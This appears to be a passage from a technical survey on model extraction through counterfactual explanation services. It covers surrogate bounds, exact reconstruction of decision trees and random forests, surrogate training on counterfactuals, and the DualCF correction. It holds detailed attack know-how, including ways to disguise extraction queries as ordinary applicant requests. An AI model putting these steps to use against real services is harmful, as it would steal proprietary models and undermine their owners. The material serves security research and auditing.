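An attacker can also train a surrogate that matches the target's output at the counterfactuals, instead of assembling planes. Dissanayake and Dutta bound how far the two models can differ elsewhere if their outputs change slowly. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a model's output can change per unit of distance. Let γ₁ be this constant for the target and γ₂ for the surrogate.

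Suppose both models are ReLU networks and give the same probability at every counterfactual. Consider an input x in a boundary cell of side ε that contains a counterfactual w. The distance between x and w is at most the diagonal of the cell, ε√d. Moving from w to x changes the target's output by at most γ₁ times this distance and the surrogate's by at most γ₂ times it. Since the outputs are equal at w, their difference at x is at most

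(γ₁ + γ₂) ε√d

This holds for all boundary cells at once with probability at least 1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ.

A corollary covers other models whose outputs change slowly. If every point on the target's boundary is within a distance δ of some counterfactual, the target's and surrogate's outputs differ by at most (γ₁ + γ₂)δ there. For example, if γ₁ and γ₂ are both 2 and δ is 0.05, the outputs differ by at most 0.2, so where the target's probability is 0.5, the surrogate's is between 0.3 and 0.7.

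A small difference in probability does not always mean a small displacement of the boundary. If the surrogate's output rises by only 0.2 per unit of distance, a difference of 0.02 can move its boundary by 0.1 units. The theorem still gives an attacker a reason to keep the surrogate's output near 0.5 at the counterfactuals, and Dissanayake and Dutta base a training method on this idea.

### Knowing the type of model

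The sphere and the ten-threshold rule both show how much prior knowledge of the model can matter. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such knowledge more generally in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*. Their learner knows which type of model it is trying to reconstruct and how the service selects counterfactuals. After each answer, it discards every candidate model that would have produced a different answer.

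The table compares label queries with queries that also return the closest counterfactual. ε is the permitted error and m is the number of yes-no features. The first two rows give orders of growth for label queries, which only approximate the model, while the counterfactual queries identify it exactly.

| Type of model | Label queries | Queries with closest counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one feature | log(1/ε) | 1 |
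| Rectangular approved region, d features | d log(1/ε) | 2 |
| Approval only if every feature in an unknown set is present | m | 1 |
| Approval only if an odd number of features in an unknown set is present | m | m − 1 or m |

For the rectangle, the learner queries two opposite corners of the input space and receives the nearest and farthest corners of the rectangle. In the third row, it queries an input with every feature absent, and the counterfactual adds exactly the features the rule requires.

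Counterfactuals hardly help in the last row. Changing any one relevant feature reverses the decision, so the service can always change the same one. The learner then finds out nothing about the others.

Some rules take exponentially many queries to recover exactly, which can make exact recovery practically impossible even when near-perfect fidelity is easy. Suppose a model has 20 yes-no features. It approves anyone with feature A and rejects anyone with B but not A. It approves those with neither only if their other 18 features match one secret pattern. The service can form nearly every counterfactual by switching A, so the learner has to test the patterns one at a time. Mansouri and colleagues prove that a class containing such rules can take at least 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 queries. Yet a surrogate that ignored the secret pattern would be wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

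One lower bound on the number of queries holds for every distance measure. Its proof uses self-directed learning, in which a learner goes through all possible inputs in an order of its choice, predicting each decision and then seeing the correct one. Such a learner can find the closest counterfactual to an input by checking the other inputs in order of distance. It makes at most two mistakes per query, one on the input itself and one on the counterfactual. The number of counterfactual queries needed to identify a model is therefore at least half the number of mistakes the best self-directed learner makes in the worst case.

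### When the counterfactual is not the closest

Almost all these results depend on the service returning the closest counterfactual. According to the review *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), computing an exact counterfactual is hard for ensembles and for most single models, with decision trees and monotonic classifiers among the exceptions. These hardness results concern the worst case, and most assume yes-no features, but they suggest that many services that use neural networks will return approximate counterfactuals.

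An attacker cannot easily tell whether a returned counterfactual is the closest one. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling inputs that are nearer to the query than the counterfactual is. If one of them gets a different decision from the query, it replaces the counterfactual, and the search continues among inputs that are nearer still. They acknowledge that this may not always work well, and it becomes very inefficient with many features. Suppose a model has 20 features and a flat boundary, and the true closest counterfactual is 10% nearer than the one returned. Only about one in 400 million of the points nearer to the query than the returned counterfactual would reveal the error.

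For linear models, a small error in the counterfactual hinders the attacker little if the error shrinks quickly near the boundary. *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a service whose counterfactual may be displaced from the closest one by an amount that depends on the query's distance from the boundary. Suppose the displacement is at most the square of this distance, in an input space of diameter 1. The attacker queries the centre, then submits each counterfactual as the next query. The query's distance from the boundary is at most 0.5 at first, then at most 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0039 and 0.000015. With ten features, six queries are enough to reduce the reconstructed model's error below 1%.

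In this setting, reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes only about one extra query. But the method needs a two-sided service, since every second query is on the approved side.

Choosing the queries instead of sending random ones makes a large difference to how many are needed. If the attacker knows that the boundary passes through the centre of the input space, one query close to the centre is enough. For random queries, Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues prove only that on the order of 1/ε queries are enough, though this number does not grow with the number of features.

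Many real generators do not become more accurate near the boundary. *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) plots the target's scores for counterfactuals from several common generators. The counterfactuals often lie well past the boundary, with scores far above 0.5, partly because some features cannot change. An attacker who draws a tangent plane through such a point will put the boundary in the wrong place.

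### Several boundaries can fit the same answers

Zhao and colleagues also object to trying to recover the boundary. They argue that different classifiers can produce identical observations when queries are few and counterfactuals are one-sided, so the data do not identify a unique boundary.

The disc example confirms this, because after eight evenly spaced tangent lines the target could be either the disc or the octagon around it. Both would have returned the same eight counterfactuals, but they disagree on 2.8% of inputs drawn uniformly. An attacker who does not know that the approved region is convex also cannot rule out a separate approved region outside the certified balls.

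This is consistent with the earlier theorems. A single counterfactual identifies a linear model because the attacker knows the model is linear. For convex regions and ReLU networks, the guarantees improve only as the number of queries grows, and they require exact counterfactuals. Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who has a small, fixed set of answers and makes no such assumptions.

Fidelity can still be high, because the boundaries that fit the answers may differ mainly where there are few real applicants. Zhao and colleagues trained surrogates to copy neural networks, using 100 inputs from each class plus one-sided counterfactuals. Their method reached an average fidelity of 91% on census income data but only 70% on home-equity credit data.

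These averages can hide disagreement about borderline applicants, because most inputs may be so far from the boundary that any reasonable surrogate classifies them correctly. Zhao and colleagues therefore scored the surrogates separately on inputs that the target gave a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. When they added random noise to the census test data, their method outperformed two earlier ones by a larger margin on these inputs than on the whole test set.

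An auditor may not need to identify the correct boundary. Yadav and colleagues propose tracking all the models that fit the answers so far and choosing queries that eliminate as many as possible. The auditor can stop once the audit question has the same answer for all the remaining models. That question might be whether a decision can depend on an applicant's postcode.

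## Decision trees and random forests: exact copies by dividing the input space

An attacker can identify a decision tree's boundary exactly, but only if the service answers a more specific request than an ordinary counterfactual query.

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, such as whether income is at most £30,000. The results lead to an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds the decision. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each trained on a random variation of the same data. Gradient boosting, another common method, trains trees one after another and adds up their scores.

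Each question in a tree concerns a single feature, so a tree with two features divides the plane into rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. The tree gives every input in a rectangle the same decision. With more features, the rectangles become boxes. A forest also divides the input space into boxes, because overlaying the divisions from its trees produces a finer division of the same kind. A single tree, though possibly a very large one, can therefore reproduce the decisions of any forest.

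### Why trees need a different attack

A tree's output changes in jumps, so an applicant who earns £30,000 might get a score of 0.2 while one who earns £30,001 gets 0.9. The bound that Dissanayake and Dutta proved for slowly changing models doesn't apply to trees, because it requires a finite limit on how much the output can change per unit of distance, and a jump exceeds any such limit. Their result for convex regions doesn't apply either, since the boxes a tree approves can form an L-shape or lie far apart.

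Trees are easier to copy than smooth models in one respect. The attacker already knows that each piece of the boundary is perpendicular to one of the axes, so a counterfactual that changes only income reveals an income threshold exactly. But the attacker doesn't learn how far this piece of the boundary extends. The threshold may apply to everyone, or only to applicants under 25 with existing debts.

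### The Tree Reconstruction Attack

In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) solve this problem by querying one part of the input space at a time. The attacker submits an input and a region, defined by a permitted range for each feature. The service returns the decision on the input and either the closest counterfactual inside the region or a report that there is none.

The attacker keeps a list of unfinished regions, which at first contains only the whole input space, and repeats these steps until the list is empty:

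1. Take a region from the list and query its centre.
2. If the service returns a counterfactual, split the region at the new value of each feature that the counterfactual changed. Add the resulting parts to the list.
3. If the region contains no counterfactual, mark it as finished and assign the centre's decision to all of it.

The splits fall at real thresholds of the target, because the closest counterfactual never moves a feature further than necessary.

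Khouna and colleagues illustrate the attack on a square with sides of length 1. The attacker queries the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and receives the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the attacker splits the square at x₂ ≤ 0.4. The centre of the upper part is (0.5, 0.7), and its counterfactual reveals another split, at x₁ ≤ 0.7.

Suppose the target has no other splits. The square now consists of three rectangles: the strip at the bottom, the upper left and the upper right. The attacker queries the centre of each, and each time the service reports that the rectangle contains no counterfactual. The attack ends after five queries in total.

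The finished regions cover the whole input space, and the service has confirmed that the decision never changes inside any of them. The attacker therefore knows, without further testing, that the surrogate is functionally equivalent to the target. The attacker doesn't need to know how deep the target tree is or, for a forest, how many trees it contains. However, the method requires the decision boundary to run parallel to the axes. If the boundary were slanted, the attacker would keep splitting regions forever, because some of them would always contain both decisions.

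An attacker with a limited query budget can also stop early. At each split, the attacker provisionally assigns the query's decision to the part that contains the query and the counterfactual's decision to the other part. In the example, the provisional tree is correct after two queries, and the other three only confirm it. If the attacker stops when finished regions fill 80% of the input space, the surrogate is certain to agree with the target on that 80% and will probably agree on much of the rest.

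Khouna and colleagues process the oldest region on the list first, which spreads the early queries evenly over the input space. A different order could improve the provisional trees but wouldn't change the total number of queries, because the attacker has to process every region.

### Comparison with an attacker who knows the tree

Some trees are inherently harder to copy than others, so a query count alone doesn't show whether an attack is efficient. Khouna and colleagues use competitive analysis, a method from research on online algorithms, which must act before they have all the relevant information. For example, researchers compare the route length of a robot exploring an unfamiliar house with the shortest route for a robot that already has the floor plan. Khouna and colleagues compare an attacker's query count with that of an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to prove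 that it is correct. An attack has a competitive ratio of c if it never needs more than c times as many queries as this informed attacker.

Let sᵢ be the number of different thresholds on feature i, m the number of features and n the total number of thresholds. Proposition 3.6 in the July 2025 version of the paper gives the ratio, which simplifies to

C = (2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(sₘ + 1) − 1) / (2n + 1)

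The top line shows the number of queries the attack makes in the worst case, when it has to extend every threshold across the whole input space, dividing it into (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(sₘ + 1) boxes. The attacker starts with one box and each counterfactual adds another, so creating B boxes takes B − 1 queries, and confirming them takes B more.

The number of boxes depends heavily on how the thresholds are distributed across features. For a tree with 20 thresholds, the attack needs 41 queries if they are all on a single feature, but can need 6,249 if there are four on each of five features.

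The attack can waste queries by finding the same threshold more than once. Suppose a lender's model refers every applicant with x₂ above 0.7 to a human. It rejects the others if x₁ is at most 0.6 and approves them if it is higher. The attacker queries (0.5, 0.5), and the closest counterfactual changes x₁ to just over 0.6. The attacker then splits the whole square at x₁ = 0.6, although this threshold matters only where x₂ is at most 0.7. Both sides of the split contain the threshold at x₂ = 0.7, so the attacker has to find it twice. Each side takes three queries, one to find the threshold and two to confirm the resulting parts, which makes seven in total including the first query.

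By the paper's count, the informed attacker needs five queries, one for each of the two thresholds and one for each of the three leaves. In slides from October 2025, Khouna and colleagues divide by n + 1 instead of 2n + 1, which reduces the count to three. Three queries are enough because an attacker who knows the tree doesn't need to rediscover the thresholds, and can submit each leaf as a region and have the service confirm that it contains no counterfactual.

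With more features, the waste multiplies. The table shows the worst case for trees with one threshold on each feature.

| Features | Tree Reconstruction Attack | Informed attacker, July 2025 paper | Informed attacker, October 2025 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 63 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 21 | 11 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 41 | 21 |

In these worst cases, the target is a tree with a single long branch. The thresholds are placed so that the attacker finds them in reverse order, starting with the one the tree tests last. Each split then cuts through all the remaining thresholds and leaves a copy of each on both sides.

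By Proposition 3.7, no divide-and-conquer attack on two or more features can achieve a better ratio, so querying a corner or a random point instead of the centre wouldn't help. The proof uses an opponent who decides where the thresholds are only after seeing each query, and who always puts the least useful threshold closest to the queried point.

This result covers only attacks that split a region and then treat the parts separately. An attacker who combines what they learn in different parts can use fewer queries. In the lending example, once the attacker has found the threshold x₂ = 0.7 in the left half, they can query the whole strip above 0.7 as one region. The service finds no counterfactual there, and the attacker checks the rectangles below with two more queries. This takes five queries in total instead of seven. Khouna and colleagues suggest methods beyond divide and conquer for future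 work.

### Copying trees and forests trained on real data

Trees trained on real data are usually much easier to copy than the worst case. Khouna and colleagues used five datasets: census income data, credit-card defaults, German credit records, student grades and COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records used to predict reoffending. The number of features ranged from five for COMPAS to 43 for the student data. For each dataset they trained 40 target trees, five at each maximum depth from four to ten levels and five with no depth limit.

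Khouna and colleagues compared their attack with three others. Two of these, from Aïvodji and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, train a surrogate on counterfactuals and don't guarantee that it is equivalent to the target. The comparison gave these two attacks favourable conditions, including surrogates of the same type as the target and approximate counterfactuals, which worked better for them than exact ones.

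The third, PathFinding, is the attack on trees that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016. It uses no counterfactuals, but the service must return an identifier for the leaf that each input reaches. A precise confidence score can serve as the identifier if no two leaves share a score. The attacker changes one feature at a time to find the values at which the identifier changes. This reveals the edges of one leaf's box, and the attacker then moves on to the neighboring boxes.

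PathFinding needs many queries because it has to search for each threshold. In the experiments, it located thresholds to within 0.00001. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, this takes about 17 queries if the attacker halves the remaining interval each time, whereas one counterfactual gives the threshold directly. PathFinding also doesn't work on random forests.

Khouna and colleagues measured fidelity on 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the input space. On all five datasets, their attack had higher average fidelity than the two trained surrogates at every query budget. It usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding to copy a tree exactly. The advantage was smaller for large trees trained on the census and student data, which have the most features. This is expected from the theory, since the number of boxes can multiply with each additional feature.

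The results for random forests are more striking, but they come from COMPAS alone, which has only five features. The table gives the average number of queries needed for an exact copy. The last column is for a simpler generator, whose counterfactuals lie at the boundary but are not necessarily the closest ones to the input.

| Trees in the forest | Queries with closest counterfactuals | Queries with the simpler generator |
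|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| 25 | 138.8 | 140.0 |
| 50 | 147.6 | 149.2 |
| 75 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 100 | 129.6 | 130.4 |

Khouna and colleagues gave the two rival attacks 3,000 queries per forest. The rivals also copied the forests closely, with average fidelity between 98% and 100% on test data and at least 99% on uniform inputs. The researchers chose 3,000 to give the surrogates time to converge, so it isn't a measure of how many queries the rivals needed. The clearest advantage of the Tree Reconstruction Attack on these forests is the proof that its copy is exact.

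The number of queries grew much more slowly than the size of the forest. The forests of five trees had 487 nodes on average, counting both questions and leaves, and those of 50 trees had 9,151. The larger forests had almost 19 times as many nodes but took only twice as many queries. Across all the forests, Khouna and colleagues estimated that queries grew in proportion to the number of nodes raised to the power 0.38. At this rate, a forest with twice as many nodes takes about 30% more queries.

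The reason is that the attacker copies the forest's combined decision, not its individual trees. Many trees in a forest contain similar splits, and many of their thresholds never change the outcome of the vote. If each counterfactual changed only one feature, 147.6 queries correspond to about 74 boxes, so a tree with about 74 leaves can replace a forest with more than 9,000 nodes. Emine, Forel and colleagues developed a method that uses the same redundancy to prune a tree ensemble to a smaller one with identical predictions on every possible input.

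It's unclear how well the attack would work on a forest with 40 features. Redundancy would still help, but combining the votes of many trees could divide the input space into far more boxes than is possible with five features. The theory also covers gradient boosting, although the experiments don't include it.

### Would a real service answer these requests?

The attack depends on a service that accepts a region with each query and reliably reports when the region contains no counterfactual. A provider can build such a service with Parmentier and Vidal's exact solver, which accepts restrictions on features, so the provider can limit the search to the region. If the region contains no counterfactual, the solver can prove it.

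A provider might allow such requests without seeing them as a risk, because applicants have good reasons to limit the advice they get. For example, someone may be able to raise their income by at most £5,000 and be unwilling to move house. Users can define a region if the interface lets them set a range for each feature. The attack always queries the centre of a region, so each request looks like one from an applicant who has set limits on either side of their current values.

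Many services won't let users name the region to search. A bank that sends each rejected applicant a letter with one suggested change, for example, chooses the limits itself. An attacker can still collect thresholds from such letters, but can't easily prove that the decision is the same throughout a region. In the example on the unit square, the upper-left rectangle is 0.7 wide and 0.6 high. Without a named region, the closest counterfactual to its centre lies on the bottom edge, 0.3 away, so the decision is guaranteed only inside a circle of that radius, which covers 67% of the rectangle. Further queries would add more circles, but no finite number of them could fill the corner where the two thresholds meet.

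One-sided services also prevent the proof. If the centre of a region is an approved input, the service gives no explanation, so the attacker can't tell whether the region also contains rejected inputs. The attacker can use label queries to look for a rejected input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the region contains none.

An attacker can sometimes overcome frozen features by repeating the attack for each possible value. If the service never changes an applicant's age, a report that no counterfactual exists applies only to applicants of that age. The attacker would have to run the attack for every possible age, up to 63 times if ages run from 18 to 80 in whole years. A frozen yes-no feature requires only two runs.

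It matters much less whether the counterfactual is the closest one. The simpler generator in the forest experiments first looks for a training record in the region that gets a different decision. If there is none, it tries up to 1,000 random points. Once it finds a suitable point, it moves that point towards the query until the point reaches the boundary. The attack needed almost the same number of queries with this generator as with the exact solver.

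The generator can miss a counterfactual. If inputs with a different decision fill 0.1% of a region, 1,000 random points have a 37% chance of missing them all. The attacker then marks the region as finished when it isn't. This happened with some trees trained on the census data, and the average fidelity came close to 100% but never reached it. Khouna and colleagues found DiCE, the generator of Mothilal and colleagues, even less suitable because it often failed to return a valid counterfactual when they restricted it to a region.

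If the service doesn't accept regions, an attacker could imitate the simpler generator with label queries, but checking each finished region would take about 1,000 of them. For a forest whose decisions form 74 boxes, that comes to about 74,000 queries, compared with about 150 on a service that does the search itself. Even then, the attacker wouldn't have proof that the copy is exact.

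## Training a surrogate on counterfactuals

The exact attacks on linear models and trees calculate where the decision boundary lies, so each works only on the type of model it was designed for. The method that Aïvodji and colleagues published in 2020 works on any classifier, but it doesn't guarantee how closely the copy will match the original. The attacker trains a new model, using the service's answers as labelled examples.

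### From answers to a training set

The attack has four steps:

1. Choose n inputs.
2. Submit each one and record the decision and the counterfactual.
3. Label each input with its decision and each counterfactual with the decision that it would receive.
4. Train a surrogate on the resulting 2n examples.

Labelling the counterfactuals takes no further queries. If there are two classes, a counterfactual belongs to the opposite class from the input. If there are more, the service has to return the counterfactual's class, which it would normally do.

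When the surrogate is a neural network, training adjusts its weights to minimise

(average of −log p over the 2n examples) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

Here p is the probability the surrogate assigns to the target's decision on an example. The first term is large when the surrogate confidently contradicts the target. The second term, L1 regularisation, discourages needlessly complicated models, and λ sets its strength.

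This formula treats inputs and counterfactuals alike. It doesn't use the fact that a counterfactual usually lies near the decision boundary, which the exact attacks relied on. This omission causes boundary shift, which later methods are designed to correct.

Aïvodji and colleagues describe the training set as "balanced by construction". Suppose an attacker submits 250 census records and the target predicts a high income for 50 of them. The decisions alone give the attacker 50 high-income examples and 200 low-income ones. The counterfactuals add 200 high-income examples and 50 low-income ones, which brings both classes to 250.

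Balance matters because a surrogate trained on the 250 decisions alone could get 80% of them right by predicting a low income for everyone. On the balanced set, the same prediction gets only 50% right, so the surrogate has to learn how the classes differ to do better.

The classes balance exactly only if the service is two-sided and returns one counterfactual per query. In the example, a one-sided service that explains only low-income predictions gives 250 high-income examples and 200 low-income ones, which is still close to balanced. A two-sided service that returns three counterfactuals per query reverses the original imbalance, giving 650 high-income examples and 350 low-income ones.

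An attacker with only the 250 decisions could also balance the training data, without making more queries, by giving each of the 50 scarce examples four times as much weight. Unlike this reweighting, the counterfactuals add 250 examples, many of them nearer to the boundary than a typical record.

Unlike in the Tree Reconstruction Attack, no input depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send all the queries in one batch. The attacker can also use explanations that other people have already received, if the original inputs are available too.

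### The first experiment

Aïvodji and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets. Adult Income contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) defines the task as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 7,214 criminal defendants from Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Default Credit covers 29,986 credit-card customers in Taiwan. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) lists features that include each customer's credit limit and six months of bills, payments and delays in 2005.

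For each dataset, a target model was trained on 67% of the records, and 16.5% were set aside for testing. The attacker drew queries from the remaining 16.5%, the attack pool, so in this first scenario the attacker has real records from the same population as the training data. DiCE returned one counterfactual per query.

The targets were small neural networks. According to the paper's text, they had hidden layers of 75 and 50 neurons for Adult Income and COMPAS, and one hidden layer of 50 for Default Credit. The paper's list of architectures includes another layer of 100 neurons before these, which may have been counted as the input layer in the text. The targets' test accuracy was 84.7% for Adult Income, 66.3% for COMPAS and 80.7% for Default Credit.

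The attacker made 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 queries, and the researchers repeated each attack with ten random samples from the pool. They ran four variants, depending on whether the attacker knew the target's architecture and whether the generator used the training data. Neither made much difference, so the table averages fidelity over all four. The last column is for surrogates trained on the target's decisions for the whole attack pool, without counterfactuals.

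| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 89.2% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 81.3% (8,059 labels) |
| COMPAS | 88.1% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 71.4% or 85.0% (1,192 labels) |
| Default Credit | 97.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 88.5% (4,948 labels) |

In two of the Default Credit variants, neighbouring query counts have the same fidelity and the same accuracy to two decimals. This looks like a copying error, though correcting it would probably change the averages very little.

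Most of the fidelity came from the first 100 queries. On Adult Income, ten times as many queries only halved the disagreement, from about 11% to about 5%. If that pattern continued, reaching 99% fidelity would take more than 200,000 queries, several times the number of records in the dataset. Four data points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that this kind of training needs far more queries to produce a near-perfect copy than a good one.

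The ten repetitions behind the COMPAS averages at 1,000 queries were also not fully independent. The pool held only about 1,192 records, so any two samples of 1,000 shared roughly 840.

With 1,000 queries, the surrogates were about as accurate as their targets. They were right in about 84% of cases on Adult Income and about 80.5% on Default Credit. On COMPAS they scored between 66.5% and 67.0%, slightly above the target's 66.3%. A thief who wants a working product would therefore lose almost no accuracy by using these copies. But the COMPAS surrogates disagreed with the target about 7% of the time, so someone using them to predict its decision on a particular defendant would be wrong that often.

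### A baseline that probably learned nothing

The comparison in the last column makes counterfactuals seem very valuable. On Adult Income, 100 queries with counterfactuals gave a better copy than 8,059 decisions without them. The review by Oksuz and colleagues repeats a related claim from the paper, that an attacker who knows nothing about the data distribution can beat ordinary extraction that uses eight times as many labels.

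The accuracy of these ordinary surrogates suggests a different explanation, because a model that always predicted the majority class would score almost exactly the same. On Adult Income, their accuracy was 76.06%, and 76.07% of the people in the full dataset earn $50,000 or less. On Default Credit, it was 77.86%, and the majority class makes up 77.88% of the dataset (23,364 of 30,000 customers), according to OpenML, an online repository of datasets.

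The results provide more evidence. For Adult Income, the paper reports a baseline with 81.28% fidelity and 76.06% accuracy both when the attacker knew the architecture and when the attacker had to try several others. The two Default Credit baselines are also identical. Different networks trained on thousands of examples would rarely agree to two decimals on both measures unless they all made the same constant prediction. The researchers might have trained one baseline and reported its results twice, but this is less likely because the two COMPAS baselines differ.

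The fidelity figures are also consistent with a constant surrogate. For such a surrogate to reach them, the Adult Income target must have predicted a high income for 18.7% of the test set, and the Default Credit target a default for 11.5%. Both shares are plausible for targets with the reported accuracy.

The Adult Income and Default Credit baselines therefore probably predicted the same class for every input, though the paper does not say so. If so, the comparison greatly overstates what counterfactuals add. A competent attacker with 8,059 labels should do much better, since even a single-feature rule can predict income in the Adult Income dataset with about 80% accuracy.

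L1 regularisation could produce such a collapse. If the penalty on the weights exceeds the benefit of fitting the data, training drives the weights towards zero, and the network gives every input the same probability. On Adult Income, with about 19% of decisions in the minority class, the best constant prediction has an average loss of 0.48. On a balanced training set, it has a loss of 0.69, so fitting the data can reduce the loss by more. But imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because the target learned successfully from similarly unbalanced data, with about four times as many records.

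The comparison on COMPAS is fairer because the numbers of queries are similar. The ordinary surrogate reached 85.0% fidelity with 1,192 decisions and a choice of architectures. Fidelity was about 93% when the attacker used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals and the same choice of architectures. This gain is substantial, but much smaller than the gain over the other COMPAS baseline, which used the target's own architecture and reached only 71.4%. That lower figure probably reflects poor training, since a different network reached 85.0% with the same decisions.

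According to Oksuz and colleagues, an attacker who uses explanations should be compared with one who has the same knowledge and query budget but no explanations. The Adult Income and Default Credit comparisons also changed the number of queries, and apparently compared a surrogate that had learned with one that had not.

This changes how impressive the fidelity figures for surrogates trained on counterfactuals are, but it doesn't cast doubt on the figures themselves. If a constant prediction agrees with the Default Credit target 88.5% of the time, then 98.3% fidelity means the surrogate eliminated about 85% of the remaining disagreement. On Adult Income, 94.7% fidelity means it eliminated about 71%. The attacker who knew nothing about the data distribution reached only 84% to 86% on Adult Income with 1,000 queries, a few points better than a constant prediction.

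### Replications and other data

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with a better comparison, giving every attacker the same number of queries and averaging over 100 runs. They used two artificial datasets with two features each, two credit datasets, and Boston house prices split at the median. The targets were again small neural networks. Surrogates trained with counterfactuals agreed with the target more often than those trained on decisions alone, even when the label-only attacker chose inputs spread widely over the available data.

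The advantage shrank as the number of queries grew because, according to Wang and colleagues, a large number of decisions is enough to train a good surrogate without counterfactuals. This is another reason to distrust a baseline in which a surrogate trained on thousands of decisions did worse than one trained on 100 queries with counterfactuals.

They also tested the argument about class balance on Give Me Some Credit, one of the credit datasets, which records whether borrowers ran into financial distress. The attacker's pool contained five times as many good borrowers as bad ones, while the evaluation set stayed balanced. The label-only attacks varied more from run to run than they had with a balanced pool, while the attacks with counterfactuals remained more stable. This supports the claim that counterfactuals protect the attacker from unbalanced data, but it does not show how much of that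 protection a label-only attacker could get by reweighting the scarce class.

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021) used counterfactuals to extract cybersecurity models, including neural networks and gradient-boosted trees. As Oksuz and colleagues describe it, counterfactuals extend the attacker's data into other classes, which helps when the attacker's own samples come mostly from one class. Kuppa and Le-Khac combined this with distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing model's outputs. Their surrogates did better than surrogates trained on predictions alone or by distillation without counterfactuals.

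These results extend the method beyond credit and census records. The results on boosted trees, and later tests on random forests by Khouna and colleagues, also show that the target need not be a neural network.

Dissanayake and Dutta tested the attack on a one-sided service, which removes the attack's exact balance. With 400 queries, average fidelity on test data was 91% or 92% for the Adult Income, COMPAS and home-equity credit data. The Adult Income and COMPAS figures are close to the original ones, which suggests that the attack does not depend on exact balance.

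Default Credit is the exception, with an average fidelity of 89% instead of the original 98%. Fidelity also varied widely between runs, with a reported spread of 8.9 percentage points, so an attacker with a single attempt could get a much worse copy than the average suggests. One-sidedness may account for part of the gap, but the targets and the counterfactual generator also differed. The training method accounts for more of the gap. On the same one-sided service and with the same 400 queries, Dissanayake and Dutta raised average fidelity on Default Credit to 99% by changing how the surrogate learns from the counterfactuals.

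## Correcting the boundary shift

The ten-point gain on Default Credit came from correcting boundary shift, a flaw in ordinary surrogate training. When the attacker treats counterfactuals as typical members of their class, the surrogate's decision boundary moves away from the target's.

### How ordinary training moves the boundary

Suppose a model has a single feature, ranging from 0 to 1, and approves every input of 0.60 or above. The attacker submits 0. The service rejects it and returns the counterfactual 0.62, just past the boundary. The attacker now has a rejected example at 0 and an approved example at 0.62, and any boundary between them fits the data.

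A learner that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both examples puts it halfway between them, at 0.31. Logistic regression converges to the same boundary if it trains long enough without a penalty on its weights, and neural networks often behave similarly. The surrogate then wrongly approves everything between 0.31 and 0.60, which is 29% of the input space, although the attacker has a point only 0.02 from the true boundary.

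The generator selected 0.62 because it is only just approved, so it is not a typical approved example, though the label "approved" doesn't show this. The halfway point would be a reasonable guess if both examples were typical of their classes.

More queries reduce the shift. If the attacker submits ten random rejected inputs, the highest will be about 0.545 on average, which puts the surrogate's boundary at about 0.58. The shift is harder to reduce when there are many features, because few queries fall close to any given part of the boundary. A flexible surrogate can bend its boundary to pass halfway between each query and its counterfactual. If the queries are 0.3 from the true boundary on average, the surrogate's boundary will be off by about 0.15.

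One-sided counterfactuals make the problem worse because they all push the surrogate's boundary into the rejected region. On a two-sided service, the attacker could also submit 1 and receive a counterfactual at 0.58. The closest examples of each class would then be 0.58 and 0.62, and the surrogate's boundary would land at 0.60. With more features the correction is less exact, but counterfactuals from the two sides still push the boundary in opposite directions.

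Because the counterfactuals are one-sided, the attacker also has more approved examples than rejected ones, which further biases the surrogate toward approving too many inputs. Applicants who use such a surrogate to estimate their chances will therefore tend to be too optimistic.

### DualCF: the counterfactual of the counterfactual

Wang and colleagues traced the shift to the combination of distant queries and counterfactuals close to the boundary. Their method, DualCF, replaces the distant queries with a second set of points close to the boundary:

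1. Submit an input x and receive its counterfactual c.
2. Submit c and receive its counterfactual, c′.
3. Label c with its own decision and c′ with the decision on x.
4. Repeat for other inputs and train the surrogate on the pairs (c, c′).

In the example, the attacker submits 0.62 and receives 0.58. The boundary that separates these two points by the widest margin is at 0.60, which matches the true boundary. For linear models, the attacker can calculate the boundary from one such pair, as described earlier. The attacker can extend this to curved boundaries by training on many pairs.

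The counterfactuals can be some distance from the boundary, as long as they overshoot it by similar amounts on both sides. If the service returned 0.65 and then 0.57, the surrogate's boundary would be at 0.61. With one feature, the error is half the difference between the two overshoots. Ordinary training doesn't cancel the errors this way, because its rejected example can be any distance from the boundary.

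DualCF needs a second query for each pair. According to *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which describes both attacks, an attacker who has M queries uses M/2 of them on the initial inputs. With 100 queries, DualCF therefore yields 50 pairs, or 100 training examples, compared with 200 for ordinary training.

A variant called DualCFX also keeps the original inputs as training examples, which raises the total to 150. The attacker already has their labels, so using them requires no extra queries. They also give the surrogate some information about regions far from the boundary, where a surrogate trained only on pairs has no examples. In the one-feature example, adding the query at 0 would leave the boundary at 0.60, because the two closest points still determine the widest separation.

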